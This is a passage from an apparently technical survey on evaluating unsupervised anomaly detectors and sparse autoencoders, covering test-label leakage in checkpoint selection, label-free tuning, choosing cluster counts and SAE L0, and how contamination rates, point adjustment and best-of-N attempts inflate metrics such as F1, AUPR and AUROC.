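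Passing the test proves less, because the generator assumes that concepts are stored as directions, so its vectors cannot show whether a language model stores them that way. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used the same data to check some of SAEBench's metrics against known answers. He had to leave out automated interpretation, which needs real text for a language model to describe, and a test that changes a model's answers by altering its latents, which needs a real model. The generated vectors contain no language, and each direction has an exact position and firing rate but no meaning. An SAE that recovers these directions has solved the geometrical part of the problem, but testing whether people can understand what an SAE finds in a real model requires real text.

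## Tuning and choosing models without test labels

Once an evaluator has chosen the test data, someone still has to choose the method's settings and decide when to stop training. The developer of an ordinary classifier can try many settings and keep the one that scores best on a validation set of held-out labelled examples. For an unsupervised detector, the only labelled anomalies available are often those in the test set, so tuning is the hardest step of an evaluation to do fairly.

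The training loss cannot replace a validation score. As *Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks* (2023) points out, most deep detectors use their error on an input as its anomaly score, so a model with low error can still detect anomalies poorly. For example, an autoencoder with a large middle layer may learn to copy any input. It would then reconstruct a person lying on the road as accurately as an empty lane, so its loss would be low but it would fail to flag the person.

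*Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping* (2023) cites earlier research that found popular deep detectors highly sensitive to their settings, with no systematic way to tune them. *MacrOData* (2026), a benchmark of thousands of tabular data sets, tried only five random settings per method, and the deep detectors' scores still varied substantially. Mainly because of this sensitivity, the deep detectors could not compete on average with the best of the older, simpler ones. A developer who could pick the best setting for each data set would make the deep detectors look much better.

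### Choosing with the test labels

Oracle selection, or choosing by the score on the labelled test data, can inflate a result even when all the candidates are equally good. Suppose a training run saves ten checkpoints, which are copies of the network at different stages. All ten have a true AUROC of 0.80, the score they would get on an unlimited supply of test data. The actual test set is finite, and it adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each measured score. The largest of ten such errors (if they follow a normal distribution) is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the best checkpoint will show an AUROC of about

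0.80 + 1.54 × 0.02 ≈ 0.83

With 100 checkpoints the figure would be 0.85. The detector is no better, but it appears to beat a rival whose developer honestly reports 0.82.

Unlike the checkpoints in this example, neighbouring real checkpoints make similar mistakes on the same test set, which reduces the inflation. Some real checkpoints are also better than others, so part of the gain may be genuine. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, measured the combined effect and then tried to separate the inflation from the genuine improvement.

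Lu and Yan studied detectors that train only on normal graphs and then look for unusual ones. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. They tested the 12 detectors in the UB-GOLD benchmark and nine more recent ones on nine data sets of small molecules, proteins and social networks.

In UB-GOLD's released code, all 12 detectors keep the checkpoint with the highest test AUROC. The paper that introduced the benchmark discloses that hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, were tuned on test data, and it calls its results upper bounds, but it does not mention the checkpoint rule. According to the code's history, the developers added a validation set in May 2024 that contained only normal graphs, so AUROC was undefined on it. Later that day they added code to select the checkpoint with the highest validation AUROC, and the next day they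 replaced the validation set with the test set. Of 14 other code bases that Lu and Yan examined, eight used test labels to select checkpoints or hyperparameters, five did not, and one could not be determined. Lu and Yan make no claim about intent or about whether the published numbers came from the released code.

For the main comparison, Lu and Yan held out 20% of the normal training graphs, trained each detector for its full budget and used three rules to choose a checkpoint from the same run. The oracle rule takes the checkpoint with the highest test AUROC, the second rule takes the last checkpoint, and normal-only validation takes the one with the lowest average anomaly score on the held-out graphs. Lu and Yan kept hyperparameters the same under all three rules, using values tuned on test data in UB-GOLD or, for the recent methods, released values.

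Scores are AUROC multiplied by 100. Across the 12 benchmark detectors, the oracle rule scored an average of 5.12 points higher than the last checkpoint (95% interval 3.97 to 6.24) and 4.13 points higher than normal-only validation (3.32 to 4.79). Each of the 12 gained at least two points on average over both alternatives. The eight recent methods that have checkpoints gained 6.69 points over the last checkpoint and 7.47 over normal-only validation. When the anomalies came from a different data set than the normal graphs, the 12 benchmark detectors gained 9.84 points over the last checkpoint.

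The table shows five detectors, all under the same oracle rule. For the last column, Lu and Yan retrained the detectors with the default hyperparameters and chose the checkpoint using only normal validation data.

| Detector | Oracle | Last checkpoint | Normal-only validation | Defaults, normal-only validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVTGAD | 76.1 | 71.0 | 71.1 | 66.5 |
| SIGNET | 74.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 69.3 |
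| GLADMamba | 74.2 | 69.8 | 63.7 | 63.3 |
| GOOD-D | 72.3 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| OCGTL | 72.1 | 68.7 | 68.8 | 60.1 |

CVTGAD and SIGNET remain the top two detectors under all three checkpoint rules, though they swap places under normal-only validation. Lower ranks are less stable. Among all 21 detectors and some simple reference methods, GLADMamba falls from third to twelfth when normal-only validation replaces the last checkpoint. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they are identical. For the 12 benchmark detectors, τ was 0.76 between the oracle rule and normal-only validation, with a wide interval from 0.36 to 0.85. It was 0.70 between normal-only validation and the last checkpoint, so changing the rule can reorder the detectors even when neither rule uses test labels.

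To find out how much of the gain was real, Lu and Yan split the test graphs in half, selected a checkpoint on one half and reported its score on the other. They left out one data set because it required too much computation. Checkpoints chosen this way beat the last checkpoint by 2.86 points. Choosing checkpoints on the same half used for reporting added another 3.64 points. That is a little over half of the total gain, and it would not carry over to new graphs.

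They also shuffled the test labels 200 times and took the best checkpoint each time. It beat the last checkpoint by 3.80 points on average, compared with 5.32 for the real labels. The 3.80-point gain is due to chance, because no checkpoint can be truly better at predicting shuffled labels. It is an upper bound on the chance gain under the oracle rule, because this search covered every checkpoint, while the oracle rule stops after 30 evaluations without improvement.

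The size of the effect depends on the test data. *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that find unusual nodes within one large graph, such as fraudulent accounts. These detectors are only partly unsupervised, because they train with 50 labelled anomalies of one class and must also detect anomalies from classes they have never seen. For the paper's own detector, OUTPOST, the oracle rule added 0.045 to 0.080 to the AUROC on three small graphs whose "anomalies" were relabelled ordinary classes. It added only 0.002 to 0.014 on three graphs with observed fraud.

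The honest rule in this study picks the checkpoint that does best on 30 further anomalies of the known class. It changed the leader on two of the seven graphs on which all three detectors ran. On the Photo graph, the DEMO detector came first with 0.888 under the oracle rule but last with 0.774 under the honest one. The other two detectors scored 0.793 and 0.791 under the honest rule, a gap far smaller than the variation between seeds. The result therefore discredits the old ranking but does not show which of those two is better.

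Hossain and colleagues attribute the difference in the oracle gain to how the benchmarks were made. Unseen anomaly classes may also contribute. The fraud graphs have a single anomaly class, so their validation anomalies resemble their test anomalies, whereas the relabelled graphs also test classes that are missing from the validation set. Unseen classes cannot be the whole explanation, because two much larger relabelled graphs also have them and showed a gain of only about 0.02.

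### Choosing without the test labels

The easiest way to avoid tuning on test labels is to fix the settings in advance, usually at the defaults that come with the code. In Lu and Yan's comparison, the 12 benchmark detectors scored 1.53 points lower on average with defaults than with test-tuned hyperparameters, with normal-only validation in both cases. The effect varied widely between methods. OCGTL lost almost nine points, while SEGO, one of the recent methods, did better with its defaults. Fixed defaults favour methods whose designers chose them well, and those designers may have used the same public data sets, including their labels, to choose them.

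Normal-only validation is also easy, since normal data are plentiful, but it cannot measure how a detector handles anomalies. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), which studies faults in the interior sounds of electric vehicles, notes that the method assumes a model good at rebuilding normal data is also good at detecting faults. Lu and Yan found that choosing checkpoints this way was about one point better on average than keeping the last one, but it can fail badly. On the MUTAG data set, it led to checkpoints of SEGO and GLADMamba with AUROCs of 14.5 and 23.9, far below chance, when keeping the last checkpoint would have given 76.8 and 66.8.

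A separate tuning set with different anomalies avoids this blindness. OpenOOD's set of withheld image classes and the 30 known-class anomalies of Hossain and colleagues are both examples. Where no real anomalies are available, developers can make some. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) describes a procedure for images:

1. Split the available normal images into a seed group and a held-out group.
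2. Turn the seed images into artificial anomalies, either by changing a small region or by altering the style of the whole image with a generative model.
3. Mix the artificial anomalies with the held-out normal images, and keep the detector that separates the two best.

Choosing a model with artificial anomalies works only as well as those anomalies imitate real ones. A detector that spots pasted patches well may still miss fog. In a pilot with four graph detectors, Lu and Yan tried rules for choosing checkpoints based on artificial anomalies that kept each graph's number of nodes and edges. None of the rules beat validation on normal data alone, on average.

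An evaluator can also report the average score over a range of settings instead of choosing one. This is the score a user can expect from picking a setting at random. Computing it requires running every setting, and the result depends on the range, since adding a few unreasonable settings lowers the average without changing the method. When Lu and Yan averaged the AUROC over all recorded checkpoints, the result was 5.22 points below the oracle score, only slightly worse than using the last checkpoint.

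The most ambitious approach calculates a quality score from the detector's output alone. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, tested seven families of such internal criteria. They combined eight detection algorithms with various settings to get 297 candidate models, ran them on 39 data sets and used each criterion to select one model per data set. They used the labels only afterwards, to evaluate the selected models.

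Some of these criteria score each model by itself. The Xie-Beni index, for example, divides a model's anomaly scores into a high group and a low group, and compares the spread within the groups with the distance between them. A clear gap is supposed to indicate a good detector, but Ma and colleagues point out that a model that randomly gives each input a 0 or a 1 would look excellent. Other criteria choose the model whose ranking of the inputs agrees best with the rankings of the other models.

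No criterion of the first kind was significantly better than picking a model at random. The consensus criteria were better than random but only matched an isolation forest with random settings. An isolation forest is a simple detector that splits the data at random and flags the points that take few splits to isolate. Average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve, was 0.342 for a random pick, 0.354 for the Xie-Beni index, 0.399 for the isolation forest and 0.404 for the best consensus criterion. Training 297 models to match one quick isolation forest makes little sense. One criterion, which trains a separate classifier for every data point, needed more than 16 days on the largest data set.

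The isolation forest was only about as good as the 84th-best model on each data set, so a better criterion could improve results considerably. All eight algorithms were older, shallow methods, so the study does not directly show how the criteria work for deep networks. Lu and Yan's results for deep graph detectors also suggest room for improvement. They compared several ways of choosing a checkpoint without labels, including the lowest training loss and the halfway point of training, and each fell more than four points short of the oracle on average.

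Developers who have no test labels can use labels from other data sets to choose settings. Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Hyperparameter Optimization for Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, recorded the performance of many settings on existing labelled benchmarks and used those records to predict which would do well on a new, unlabelled data set. They report average improvements of 58% over the default settings of the local outlier factor, a detector based on local density, and 66% over those of the isolation forest. The method needs a large collection of past results, and a developer has to assume that the new data resemble some of the old data.

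### The number of clusters

To choose the number of failure clusters, k, Fahmy and colleagues used the bend, or knee, in the curve of within-cluster variation, after which further clusters bring little improvement. The silhouette is a common alternative. For each item, let a be its average distance to the other items in its cluster and b its average distance to the items in the nearest other cluster. The item's silhouette is

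s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An item's silhouette score is close to 1 when the item is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and negative when it is closer to another cluster. The analyst picks the number of clusters, k, that gives the highest average score.

Both rules choose the number of clusters from the distances between points, which may not match the number of causes an engineer wants to find. Suppose eight failures of a gaze-detection network lie on a line at 0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24 and 25. The first two have a closed left eye, the next two a closed right eye, the next two a head turned far to the left, and the last two a head turned far to the right. The failures have four causes, but the average silhouette is 0.85 for two clusters and 0.75 for four. The sum of squared distances to the cluster centres falls from 834 for one cluster to 34 for two, 18 for three and 2 for four,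 so the knee is also at two. Both rules therefore merge the left-eye and right-eye failures. That may be harmless if the same extra training images would fix both, but neither rule takes this into account.

Density-based clustering needs no k, but the analyst must decide how close two items have to be to count as neighbours, and that distance determines how many clusters form. Evidence from anomaly detection also suggests caution about geometric criteria. Ma and colleagues tested ten measures of cluster quality, including the silhouette, and none picked detectors significantly better than chance. However, they applied the measures to anomaly scores, not to groups of failures.

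Oracle selection is possible here too. An evaluator might plant four causes of failure, try every k from 2 to 20, and report the score for the k that recovers the causes best. An engineer who does not know the causes could not obtain that score. In a fair test, the evaluator chooses k by the silhouette or knee rule, as an engineer would, without looking at the planted causes, and also reports the results for neighbouring values of k.

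### The L0 of a sparse autoencoder

The corresponding choice for an SAE is its L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Researchers have usually treated L0 as a matter of preference. They train SAEs at several values, plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower error at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value and that these plots can lead researchers to choose the wrong SAE.

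For example, suppose two true directions, "dog" and "pet", are at right angles and each has strength 1 when active. "Pet" is active in three of every four inputs where "dog" is, and the SAE may use only one latent per input. A correct "dog" latent misses the "pet" part in three of the four cases, with a squared error of 1 each time, so its average error on these inputs is 0.75. A latent halfway between the two directions reconstructs the combined cases perfectly and has a squared error of 0.5 when "dog" appears alone, for an average of 0.125. Training minimises this error, so it favours the mixed latent.

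When L0 is too low, so too few latents can be active at once, each latent mixes in parts of other concepts that tend to occur with its own, and negative amounts of concepts that rarely do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might include a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter. They prove that the correct set of directions is then not a local minimum of the expected error, so training won't settle on it, wherever it starts.

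Their experiments with generated activations show this. In one, five directions were each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five perfectly. Another SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training replaced it with mixtures of the directions. In a larger experiment with 50 directions and a true L0 of 11, a trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. A researcher relying on the usual plot would therefore have discarded the correct dictionary. Too high an L0 also produced mixtures but left many latents correct, while too low an L0 damaged every latent. Lowering L0 gradually from 20 to 11 during training still led to the correct directions, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong.

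Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a check that needs no labels for real models, where the true L0 is unknown. It measures the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents, because latents that have absorbed parts of the same concepts point in more similar directions. In the earlier matching example, the three latents have pairwise similarities of 0.48, 0 and 0.8, which average 0.43, while the average for the three true directions is 0. In the generated data, the average was lowest at the true L0.

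They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best at an L0 near 200 on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can predict a labelled property of a text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0, since values under 100 are very common in public collections.

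The evidence for a correct L0 is strong in the generated data, where the true number of active directions is known. In language models, it consists of two consistent but indirect signs, and the check is less precise. On one layer of Gemma, the similarity curve had a long, nearly flat stretch, so it could rule out very low L0 values but not identify the best one. On another layer, the curve's minimum was near 200 for one SAE design and between 250 and 300 for another. A single L0 may also not suit the whole dictionary, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

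The check also requires a developer to train a series of SAEs to find the low point. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend combining it with probing where labelled tasks exist, and consider it most useful where there are none, as with models trained on biological or chemical data. If a developer uses probing to choose L0, the published score has to come from different tasks, because reusing the same ones gives the SAE the benefit of oracle selection.

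## Scoring anomaly detectors

After tuning, an evaluator runs the detector on the test set and summarizes thousands of anomaly scores with a few metrics. The choice of metrics can matter more than the choice of detector. The same detector can have an F1 score of 0.26 on one test set and 0.92 on another. Under one scoring rule still in use, a detector that flags points at random appears to find most of the anomalies in a time series.

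### From anomaly scores to metrics

With a threshold in place, every test input falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are anomalies that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are anomalies that it misses. False positives (FP) are normal inputs that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are normal inputs that it leaves alone. The usual metrics combine these counts:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

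recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall, also known as the true positive rate, is the share of anomalies that the detector catches. The F1 score, used earlier for SAE latents, combines the two and is low if either is low.

All four need a threshold. In the earlier example with five camera frames, the two foggy frames had anomaly scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the three clear frames had 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.35, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.80. At 0.6, precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67.

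The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), like the AUROC, needs no threshold. The usual way to compute it is to rank the inputs from highest to lowest score, calculate the precision at each anomaly's rank, and average these values. The two foggy frames rank first and third, where precision is 1 and 2/3, so the AUPR is 0.83.

To compute the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, the evaluator lowers the threshold until the detector catches 95% of the test anomalies, then reports the share of normal inputs that it also flags. A perfect detector has a rate of 0, and one that does no better than chance has a rate of about 0.95. The evaluator does not have to choose a threshold, but finding it requires labelled anomalies. A developer who has none could not set the same threshold in a working system.

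### The share of anomalies in the test set

Suppose a detector catches 90% of anomalies and raises false alarms on 5% of normal inputs. In a test set of 10,000 inputs with 100 anomalies, it makes 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. If 5,000 of the inputs are anomalies, it makes 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones. The detector is equally good at telling the two kinds of input apart in both cases, but its precision and F1 depend heavily on the contamination rate, the share of anomalies in the data:

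| Contamination rate | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with normal inputs as the positive class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The AUROC is the same in all three rows because it compares one anomaly with one normal input at a time, so the number of each does not affect it. The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate does not change either.

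The last column shows why a paper needs to specify which class is positive. The definitions above treat anomalies as the positive class, but some researchers use normal inputs instead. At 1% contamination, that choice raises the same detector's F1 from 0.26 to 0.97, since most normal inputs are easy to recognise as normal.

AUPR also rises with contamination. If the test set in the five-frame example contained ten copies of each clear frame, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the AUPR would fall to 0.58, because ten clear frames would now rank above the second foggy one. A detector with random scores has an AUPR about equal to the contamination rate, which varies widely between popular test sets. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) lists rates from 0.19% for the UCR archive of time series to 90% for CIFAR-10 when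 one class counts as normal and the other nine as anomalies. An AUPR of 0.90 is therefore excellent on UCR but no better than chance on CIFAR-10. The rate can also differ between images and pixels in the same collection. In MVTec, a set of photographs of industrial products, 73% of the test images show a defect, but only 3% of the pixels belong to one.

Hermary and colleagues also found that AUROC can vary widely by chance. Across 100 runs with random scores, it averaged 0.5 at every contamination rate, but at the most extreme rates, the runs above that average exceeded it by about 0.25. This much variation is expected when a test set contains a single anomaly, because the anomaly is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, and a random detector's AUROC can therefore be anything from 0 to 1. With 100 anomalies and 9,900 normal inputs, the standard deviation would be only about 0.03.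 Readers therefore need to know the number of anomalies as well as their share of the test set.

### How a change of split raises F1

An evaluator can change the contamination rate unintentionally. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Anomaly Detection* with a one-class support vector machine, an older detector that learns a boundary around the normal data. They compared two ways of splitting a data set, keeping the detector's default settings and running each experiment 100 times.

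The textbook way to evaluate an anomaly detector is to set aside a random part of the data for testing, remove the anomalies from the rest, and train on what remains. The evaluator uses the removed anomalies to help set the threshold, then discards them. Because anomalies are scarce, many researchers prefer to move them into the test set, which then has the same number of normal inputs but far more anomalies. Setting aside a smaller part of the data for testing further raises the contamination rate (the proportion of anomalies in the test set), because the test set then has fewer normal inputs but the same number of anomalies.

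The effect on a set of heart recordings, Arrhythmia, was large:

| Split and threshold | F1 | AUPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook split, 20% for testing | 0.451 | 0.481 | 0.809 |
| Recycled anomalies, 20% for testing | 0.715 | 0.770 | 0.806 |
| Recycled anomalies, 5% for testing | 0.867 | 0.924 | 0.803 |
| The same, with the threshold that maximises F1 | 0.888 | 0.924 | 0.799 |

Arrhythmia has 452 recordings, of which 66 are anomalies. With recycling and a 5% test portion, the test set contains all 66 anomalies but only about 19 normal recordings, a contamination rate of around 77%. A detector that flagged every recording in this test set would have an F1 of 0.87, so the trained detector's increase from a modest 0.451 to 0.867 only brought it to a score that requires no detection.

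The split also changed which data set looked hardest. With the textbook split, F1 was 0.102 on KDDCUP, a set of network connections, and 0.446 on a set of thyroid patients. With recycling, KDDCUP scored higher, 0.762 against 0.647. A reader can sometimes work out from the results how the evaluator set the threshold. If precision, recall and F1 are all equal, the detector has flagged exactly as many inputs as there are anomalies, which usually means the evaluator took the contamination rate from the test labels.

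Fourure and colleagues recommend recycling the anomalies but reporting only the AUROC, and they argue against using F1 and AUPR at all. The extra anomalies make the AUROC estimate steadier. On Arrhythmia, with 20% of the data held out for testing, the standard deviation of the AUROC across runs fell from 0.065 to 0.020, while the average hardly changed.

### Rare anomalies and alarm budgets

The objection to relying on AUROC is that it can be high even when nearly all alarms are false. *Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision* (2026) explains that the false positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of normal inputs. When there are very many normal inputs, thousands of extra false alarms barely change the ROC curve.

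If a monitor checks 100,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are anomalies, the detector from the first table would catch 90 of them and raise 4,995 false alarms. Fewer than 2 in 100 alarms would be correct. If the staff can check only 300 alarms a day, the monitor can flag at most about 0.3% of normal inputs. AUROC contains almost no information about performance in that range. A detector that catches every anomaly within that limit could have an AUROC of 1.000, and one that catches none could still have an AUROC of 0.997.

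Fourure and colleagues are right that precision from one test set does not carry over to another, but a developer still needs to know what precision to expect in use. If r is the recall at the chosen threshold, f the false positive rate and α the share of anomalies expected in operation (the base rate), then

precision = αr / (αr + (1 − α)f)

If an evaluator publishes r and f, readers can calculate the precision for their own base rate. They can't do this from a precision or AUPR measured on a test set with an artificial share of anomalies, unless they can first recover r and f. The calculation still assumes that the anomalies and normal inputs in operation resemble those in the test.

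A detector's threshold should be set according to how many false alarms its users can tolerate. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) compares detectors at a target false positive rate as well as by AUROC, and checks whether they behave consistently on the test set. Stocco and Calzana also set SelfOracle's threshold from a target false positive rate. Setting a threshold this way requires only normal data, which developers usually have, whereas measuring the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate requires labelled anomalies.

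*Diffuse to Detect* (2026), a study of faulty computer chips, also sets its detection threshold by the share of good devices a manufacturer is willing to reject, which it assumes is 5%. Only about 0.22% and 0.12% of the devices in its two data sets are faulty. It then checks whether the detector finds at least one confirmed faulty device at that threshold. This test is lenient when there are many faulty devices. With 20, a detector that rejects 5% of devices at random would pass 64% of the time, so the share of faulty devices found is more informative.

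### Twelve detectors under one protocol

Alvarez, Verdier and colleagues (2022), in *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, reviewed the papers behind twelve popular detectors and found that they differed on almost every choice discussed so far:

- Some recycled the anomalies into the test set, some threw half of them away, and some made the test set half normal and half abnormal. At least one paper compared its own results with recycled anomalies to older results without them.
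- Some set the threshold from the contamination rate, while others searched for the threshold with the best score.
- The papers that introduced two of the detectors, DROCC and SOM-DAGMM, counted normal inputs as the positive class.
- Most rescaled the input values to a common range, but one did so only for some data sets.

As a result, published scores for the same detector could differ widely. One such detector, DSEBM-r, scores inputs by reconstruction error. Its designers reported an F1 of 0.84 on the thyroid data, while another group reported an F1 below 0.2.

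Alvarez and colleagues then tested all twelve detectors on five tabular data sets. Three contain network traffic with attacks as the anomalies, and the other two are Arrhythmia and the thyroid data. They trained on half of the normal records and tested on the other half plus all the anomalies, with anomalies as the positive class. They ran each deep detector 20 times on the same split and reported precision, recall, F1, AUPR and AUROC. For each detector, they used the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test labels. This treats the detectors alike, but it is oracle selection, so the F1 scores are upper bounds on what a user could achieve.

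A different method won on each data set, and the table gives the F1 scores of the five winners. The deep autoencoder is a plain autoencoder, while DUAD combines an autoencoder with clustering. NeuTraLAD learns several ways of transforming a record and checks whether the results are consistent.

| Detector | KDDCUP | NSL-KDD | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Arrhythmia | Thyroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSEBM-r | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.407 | 0.601 | 0.236 |
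| Deep autoencoder | 0.932 | 0.961 | 0.715 | 0.615 | 0.590 |
| DUAD | 0.965 | 0.945 | 0.718 | 0.608 | 0.149 |
| One-class SVM | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.454 | 0.635 | 0.681 |
| NeuTraLAD | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.734 |

The detectors' scores barely differ on KDDCUP, a popular dataset in earlier papers. All of them had an F1 of at least 0.89, and Alvarez and colleagues advise using the dataset only as a basic check. On the more recent CSE-CIC-IDS2018, F1 ranged from 0.208 to 0.718. The plain autoencoder did clearly better than MemAE (0.599) and DAGMM (0.558), two more elaborate autoencoders that earlier papers had presented as improvements.

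Scores fell sharply for the two detectors whose designers had counted normal inputs as positive. SOM-DAGMM had published F1 scores above 0.90 on both medical data sets. In the new evaluation, its scores are all about 0.60 or lower, though the values in the text and the table differ slightly. The change of positive class explains only part of the drop, because SOM-DAGMM's designers had also used anomalies for training. Alvarez and colleagues also had to write their own code for five of the twelve detectors because no official code was available, so some differences from the published scores may come from the new code.

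The results on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 also show that detectors with nearly the same F1 can behave very differently. DROCC had an F1 of 0.456, with a recall of 0.996 and a precision of 0.296. The one-class SVM had an F1 of 0.454, with a recall of 0.306 and a precision of 0.925, so it detected about three in ten attacks and its alarms were mostly reliable. About 29% of the test records were attacks, so a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.29 and nearly the same F1 as DROCC. DROCC's AUROC of 0.511 confirms that it had learned almost nothing useful about these attacks.

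Alvarez and colleagues conclude that AUPR is more informative than AUROC, which they consider too optimistic. They point to the autoencoder, which scored 0.882 on AUROC but 0.689 on AUPR on the same data set. This gap proves little by itself, because a random detector would also score lower on AUPR (0.29) than on AUROC (0.5). The change in ranking between the two metrics is better evidence. The local outlier factor ranked third by AUROC but first by AUPR, with 0.727, so it put more real attacks near the top of its list, where an analyst with limited time would look.

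### Point adjustment in time series

In a time series, an anomaly usually lasts for many measurements, and an operator may need only one alarm to start looking for a fault. Under point adjustment, a scoring rule based on this idea, the evaluator counts every point in an anomalous segment as found if the detector flags at least one of them. Each false alarm still counts separately.

A detector with no skill can do very well under this rule. Suppose it flags 2% of all points at random, in a series where anomalous segments are 100 points long and make up 5% of the data. Before adjustment, its expected recall is 0.02 and its precision is 0.05, so F1 is about 0.03. The chance that it misses all 100 points of a segment is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.13, and therefore

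adjusted recall = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

In 10,000 points, the detector now gets credit for about 434 of the 500 anomalous ones, although it flagged only about 10 of them. The number of false alarms stays at 190, so its precision rises to 434/624, or 0.70, and its F1 to 0.77. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) derives precision and recall for a random detector in the same way. Longer segments make the problem worse. If the segments were 750 points long, flagging only 0.5% of points at random would give an F1 of about 0.94.

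Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that this also happens on real benchmarks. According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), their results gave random scores the highest adjusted F1 on most of the benchmark data sets, ahead of the leading published methods, but the lowest unadjusted F1. Most papers at the time reported adjusted F1. Some still do, usually alongside other metrics, as *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) does.

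Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter version, PA%K, which adjusts a segment only if the detector has flagged at least K% of its points. With K = 20, the random detector in the example would have to flag 20 points in a segment where it flags two on average. This almost never happens, so its F1 stays at about 0.03. *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) points out that K = 0 is ordinary point adjustment, while at K = 100 one missed point prevents adjustment. Because K is arbitrary, that study and others calculate F1 for a range of values and report the area under the curve.

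PA%K gives up part of the original idea, since a detector that raises one prompt alarm per fault now scores badly. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a variant that counts a segment as found only if the alarm comes within its first few time steps. Where one warning is enough, the paper recommends the composite F-score, which combines the share of segments found with the ordinary precision over single points. The random detector would score only 0.09 on this measure, because it finds 87% of the segments but only 5% of the points it flags are abnormal.

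### Replacement metrics and the best of N attempts

Other replacements change the calculation more thoroughly. Range-based F1 scores the overlap between predicted and true segments. Affiliation F1 gives credit for alarms close to an anomaly in time. The volume under the surface (VUS) extends the area under a curve by averaging over different amounts of tolerance around each segment. It has versions for the ROC curve (VUS-ROC) and the precision-recall curve (VUS-PR).

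Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether a no-skill detector can do well on these metrics. He generated 41 sets of anomaly scores for each series without using the data, including random noise, random walks and single spikes at random positions. He called a metric inflated on a series if any of these sets reached at least 90% of the metric value achieved by the best of six real detectors. The main data were the 250 series of the UCR archive, each with one anomaly.

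The table gives the share of series on which each metric was inflated, depending on the number of attempts, N, from which the evaluator could pick the best:

| Metric | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| AUROC over single points | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K with K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

With a single attempt, none of the replacement metrics reached 25%, the level at which Lyu calls a metric gameable. With several attempts, they split into two groups. VUS-ROC was inflated on 131 series where VUS-PR was not, and no series showed the reverse.

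A series with one anomalous segment behaves much like a test set with a single anomaly, so the AUROC of a random walk can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, and the best of many attempts will be high. Repeated attempts improve precision little, because the precision of a random detector stays near the contamination rate, which has a median of 0.34% in these series. Affiliation F1 can give high scores to poor detectors. Even a single random attempt has a median score of 0.68, and a detector whose alarms are misplaced by four times the length of the anomaly still scores almost as well as the best real one.

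Lyu repeated the test on five more benchmarks, one of which had only a single series, too few to calculate a rate. No metric was gameable with one attempt. With 41 attempts, the ordering was generally the same, but there were exceptions. On SMD, a set of server measurements, the real detectors did so well that random attempts rarely came close. On NAB, a collection from several domains, even VUS-PR was inflated on 25% of series. Range-AUC-PR, a precision-recall metric, failed for a different reason. On the series where it was inflated, the real detectors also had low scores.

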